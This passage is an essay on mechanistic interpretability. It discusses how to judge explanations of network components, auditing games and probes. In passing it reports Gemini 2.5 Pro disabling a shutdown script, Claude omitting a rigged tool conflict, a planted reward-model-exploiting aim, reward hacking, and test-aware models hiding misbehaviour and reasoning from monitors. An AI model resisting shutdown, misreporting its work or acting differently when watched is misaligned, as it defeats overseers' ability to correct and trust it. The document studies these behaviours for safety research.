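The claim that a particular direction makes a chatbot refuse requests is about the network and refers to a real direction, and an experiment could contradict it. But it fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third criterion because it leaves out the steps before and after the direction. They also exclude explanations that appeal only to a part's purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. A role in Cummins's sense isn't a purpose, so it could be one step in the chain they require. They don't suggest that explanations outside their definition are useless.

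An explanation is faithful in their sense only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. Meeting this standard doesn't always settle what a component does. In the two-unit XOR network, two accounts of the units fitted every activation, and it took an intervention to tell them apart.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), are more willing to accept explanations that omit some details of the mechanism. They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the important components and how they work together. They think this is necessary for safety because nobody can test a system on every possible input. But they don't think an explanation has to describe individual weights, and they expect fairly abstract descriptions to be enough in many cases.

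One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. But researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects. This finding explains a good deal, even though it describes only what the neurons respond to and not how their weights produce the response.

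Williams and colleagues would judge such descriptions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also argue that behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms. Unusual mistakes and patterns of breakdown can suggest a sketch of the mechanism, which researchers then test inside the network. On this view, a sketch is a normal stage of research, and how much of it researchers need to fill in depends on their goals.

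Neural networks also suggest that structural detail isn't enough to complete a sketch. Neuroscientists often lack the structural data to fill the gaps in their sketches of the human brain, but as Kästner and Crook point out, a network's developers can have all of it. Attaching the file of weights to a description of the refusal direction would add every structural fact about the network but explain nothing further, because we would still need to know which weights matter and how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that an explanation must compress the facts in a way that helps people understand them.

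### A description that has worked so far

Suppose researchers claim that a certain head's output determines whether the rest of a network adds or subtracts. They randomly choose 200 pairs of questions about two-digit numbers and swap the head's activation between the two questions in each pair. The answers change as predicted every time. But the researchers don't know how the head works, and they have no reason to expect the same result with longer numbers or with questions written in words.

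If the true failure rate on such two-digit questions were above 1.5%, a run of 200 successes would have a chance of less than 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

This limit tells us nothing about other kinds of question.

For Piccinini and Craver, successful prediction isn't enough for an explanation. But the researchers did more than predict behaviour. They intervened on a specific part and observed the effect, so their description is at least a sketch. Barberis adopts a more generous standard from the philosopher James Woodward, who says we have the beginnings of an explanation when we know which changes would alter the outcome. By that standard, the description explains why the answers changed in the 200 tests. We can't yet credit it with the advantage that Barberis sees in leaving out detail, because nobody has shown that it is general.

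Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish between an explanation's accuracy, which is how well it fits the data available when someone proposed it, and its fruitfulness, which is how well it fits new data. The head's description is highly accurate, but its fruitfulness is unknown. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, which they define using this score:

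score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve its score. The descriptions "carries the operation" and "carries the operation when both numbers have two digits" fit the 200 results equally well, but the second scores lower because it is longer. That is a reason to try the simpler description first. It isn't evidence that the head does the same job for longer numbers, which the network might handle somewhere else.

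Knowing the mechanism could provide such evidence. If the weights showed that the head reads the plus or minus sign the same way however long the numbers are, we would have reason to expect it to carry information about the operation in longer sums. The researchers would still need to test some longer sums, because later components might not use its signal.

The researchers could also test longer sums without studying the weights. In a comment on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini's blog post announcing the argument, one reader defends functional analyses that predict behavior well. The reader's example is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's model of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The reader says the model predicted people's behavior with about 90% accuracy, which would be a striking accident if it explained nothing. The reader accepts that such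 an analysis explains only the steps of the task, their order and the result. If the swaps also worked on long sums and on questions in words, the description of the head's role would have similar support, but the researchers would still have to find out how the head performs that role.

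## What can role descriptions be relied on for?

The evidence we need for a role description depends on what we plan to do with it and what happens if it is wrong. A description of a head that passes 200 swap tests may be good enough for some purposes but not others.

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Cost of a wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Descriptions are right often enough to repay the effort of checking them | Wasted time |
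| Detecting a known problem | The rates of missed cases and false alarms are acceptable on inputs like those in real use | Undetected cases, or time spent on harmless ones |
| Giving assurance that a problem is absent | The method would rarely miss such a problem, even in a form nobody has seen before | Misplaced trust in a dangerous system |

### Suggesting what to investigate

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

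Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a natural language autoencoder's explanations, which suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Claude misreported the result. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

To check this account, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse feature influenced an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and Claude attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result. This is good evidence about where 491 came from, but the conclusion about deception still depends on where the word appears in the explanations.

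Even a verbalizer that often confabulates can be useful for this kind of work, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this use with an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaves. Anthropic had earlier run the game with four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, choosing that model because it had no information about the earlier game.

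The target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. The agent could question it and, depending on the condition, search its training data or use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The agent then submitted a report. To succeed, the report had to go beyond listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

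| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Pretraining documents only | No benefit, because searching the documents already worked well |
| All training data | Success rose |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's summary. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining documents, which contained the fictional Oxford study. The agents with all the data seem to have assumed that the misbehaviour came from later training, so they mainly searched there. The natural language autoencoder's advantage therefore depends partly on where an investigator would otherwise look.

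A success rate of 15% may be enough for suggesting hypotheses. If each investigation had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

If each investigation has a 3% chance of producing a correct report, ten independent investigations have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. Someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones. The investigations also may not be independent, because they all use the same autoencoder. If the autoencoder can't express a particular aim in words, repeating the investigation won't help.

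All of these investigations also used the same model, which had one planted aim. More runs would give a more precise success rate for that aim, but researchers would need to test many models with different aims to learn how often the method finds other aims.

The grading rules also limit what a success means. A report could succeed by quoting explanations that described the model's behaviour as a known reward-model bias, even without confirmation from the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed an earlier version of the rules to give credit for such evidence, which was reasonable because they had planted the aim and knew that the explanations were right. In a real audit, the auditors wouldn't know this, so the same report would be a hypothesis.

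### Detecting a known problem

When researchers know what they are looking for, they can collect examples and measure a detector's errors. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire, which published the work and sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

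A detector needs a low rate of false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains cheating, and a probe flags 90% of those transcripts and 1% of the others. In a million transcripts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The probe could still be useful for choosing transcripts for a slower check, but a flag on its own would be poor grounds for concluding that the model cheated.

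The best tool for detecting a problem may differ from the best tool for discovering it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that they worked well for suggesting unexpected hypotheses (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Simple probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

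### Two laboratories change direction

This experience contributed to the Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its reasons included self-repair, which makes interventions hard to interpret, and the persistent errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions.

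The team also spent months making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but it learned little from this measure of progress because it didn't know how accurate they had to be for any practical purpose. It now recommends testing research on proxy tasks, such as extracting an aim planted in a model. These tasks have an objective result on today's models and should indicate progress towards a goal for future ones. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods before inventing new ones.

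In one of the team's own investigations, the simplest method was enough, and the researchers didn't need to examine any activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the system would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

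Google DeepMind's main example of useful work on activations comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in existing safety tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Researchers computed a direction from a single pair of prompts, and when they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

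Even here, the usefulness of the result depends on a role description. If the direction represents being in a test, 8% is a better estimate of how the model would behave outside one. If subtracting it also disrupts something else, such as the model's judgement, some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty and notes that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Researchers therefore can't choose the best vector just by picking the one that causes the most misbehaviour.

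Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted from a long-term effort to fully understand networks' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) announced the change on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

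Lindsey's reasons also show why the simple method that worked on Gemini may not always be available. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of what determines their behaviour, researchers will have a greater need for tools that read activations, but less written reasoning to check those tools against.

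### Does a useful description have to be true?

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a role description is correct. A mistaken explanation can still lead researchers to the right training data, and a probe has the same error rates whatever we call it. Someone who wants only a good guess or a filter for familiar cases could reasonably ignore the question.

A role description matters when we apply a tool to new cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. "Detects lying" and "detects an explicit intention to lie" are equally useful descriptions on that benchmark, but someone who believed the broader one would wrongly trust the detector to catch strategic deception.

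Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a similar problem in translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor, and a particular neuron causes it to use the masculine. In the model's training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so we could describe the neuron as detecting either doctors or men.

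Both descriptions predict the neuron's activation perfectly on sentences like those in the training data. But if the neuron detects doctors, the model is basing gender on profession, which may be an unacceptable bias. If it detects men, its role in producing the masculine form is not in itself evidence of bias. Telling the two descriptions apart would take different sentences, such as ones about female doctors and male nurses, rather than more of the same kind.

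Success on known cases supports using a description on new ones only if the new cases resemble the known ones in the ways that matter. Researchers can check this for common problems by sampling from real use, but they have no cases to sample for an aim that nobody has planted or discovered. Past success can also become a poor guide if developers train a model against the detector. Dubach warns in a blog post that natural language autoencoders would stop being trustworthy if developers used their explanations as a reward, because the target model could learn to have activations that produce harmless-looking text.

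Comparing an autoencoder with a simpler method, such as keyword search, shows whether the autoencoder adds anything useful for a task, not whether its explanations are true. The explanations might be true even if keyword search does as well and the autoencoder isn't needed for that task. An autoencoder that does better has provided useful information that search didn't, but some of its explanations might still be false.

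*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers tend to lose sight of this distinction. It treats understanding and usefulness as two separate measures of success. Work on activations takes more effort than prompting a model, but it has to beat prompting on a practical measure to continue. Over time, the post argues, researchers will keep whatever improves that measure and stop asking what they have learned about the network.

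The post argues that its example, the natural language autoencoder, fails by both standards because nobody can trace the words to parts of an activation and the verbalizer may make up thoughts. The first problem is a good reason not to call the explanations mechanistic, and the second is a good reason not to rely on them for assurance. But the autoencoder has still succeeded at suggesting hypotheses, such as the one that led Anthropic to mismatched translations in its training data.

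### The case for continued reverse engineering

Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't say it should stop. Some readers thought this still undervalued it. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Having to show results within ten years might have led them to work on something else.

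Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements. Neither point is enough to decide how researchers should divide their time. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so we can learn little from their examples about how often open-ended research fails.

A stronger argument for reverse engineering is that it could help with new cases. If researchers knew how a model produces deceptive answers, they could work out whether strategic deception affects the direction that a lie detector reads or bypasses it. They couldn't learn this from more benchmark examples of explicit lies. Assurance needs this kind of knowledge most, because it concerns failures that nobody has observed.

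It may also be the use for which complete knowledge is hardest to get. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees that some people want". However, researchers can learn something about the limits of one detector without understanding the whole network. Tracing what writes to the detector's direction, and which kinds of deception do so, would be a much smaller task.

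Google DeepMind proposes judging reverse engineering by its practical results, as it does other methods. This could be unfair to research whose benefits appear only near the end, since a partial explanation of a mechanism might not help at all. But without intermediate tests, slow progress is hard to distinguish from none. The proposal also allows tests of understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. Researchers who study mechanisms can make such predictions without promising an immediate application.

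Google DeepMind says that Lindsey's team at Anthropic often explores a question out of curiosity and uses an objective task only to check the result. One project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and had no definite goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction related to the model's assistant character, which raised the practical question of whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate.

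### Proposed standards

Lee and colleagues, writing in May 2026, propose three requirements for claims about a network's internals, each suited to a different use:

- **Falsifiability, for fixing faults.** A claim about the cause of an error should specify an intervention whose result could prove it wrong.
- **Reproducibility, for finding faulty reasoning behind good answers.** Repeated analyses should find the same mechanism, and its description should still hold on unfamiliar inputs.
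- **Predictive power, for anticipating failures.** Researchers should be able to use what they know about the network to say which inputs will cause trouble before anyone sees it fail.

Some researchers think many current claims about features are inadequate. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once or has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

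Predictive power addresses the problem of new cases better than the other two requirements do. A prediction about male nurses is a real test of the translation neuron's description if nobody has tried such sentences. Reproducibility is weaker when it means only that repeated analyses agree, because they could all make the same mistake. Even a long record of successful predictions is not enough for assurance unless the predictions cover the kinds of failure people worry about.

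*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Anyone who had read only one of the first two could have relied on an incomplete account.

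In June 2026, they proposed a shared platform for continuous review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper or are now scattered across forums and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks, reporting failures as well as chosen examples, and trying several kinds of prompt when patching activations. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so if someone showed that a feature's label was wrong, readers could find the later claims that relied on it.

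Lan and colleagues compare this to the reporting standards that biologists use for experiments on gene activity. They warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want the guidelines to set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. The platform would depend on researchers taking part, and outsiders can't repeat experiments on the internals of a private model.

Other researchers can rerun a laboratory's work when it releases its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and several autoencoders for open models in May 2026, and reruns by Zhang and Turner and by Lek and colleagues followed within months. The reruns' findings about false claims would appear alongside the original results on the kind of platform that Lan and colleagues propose.
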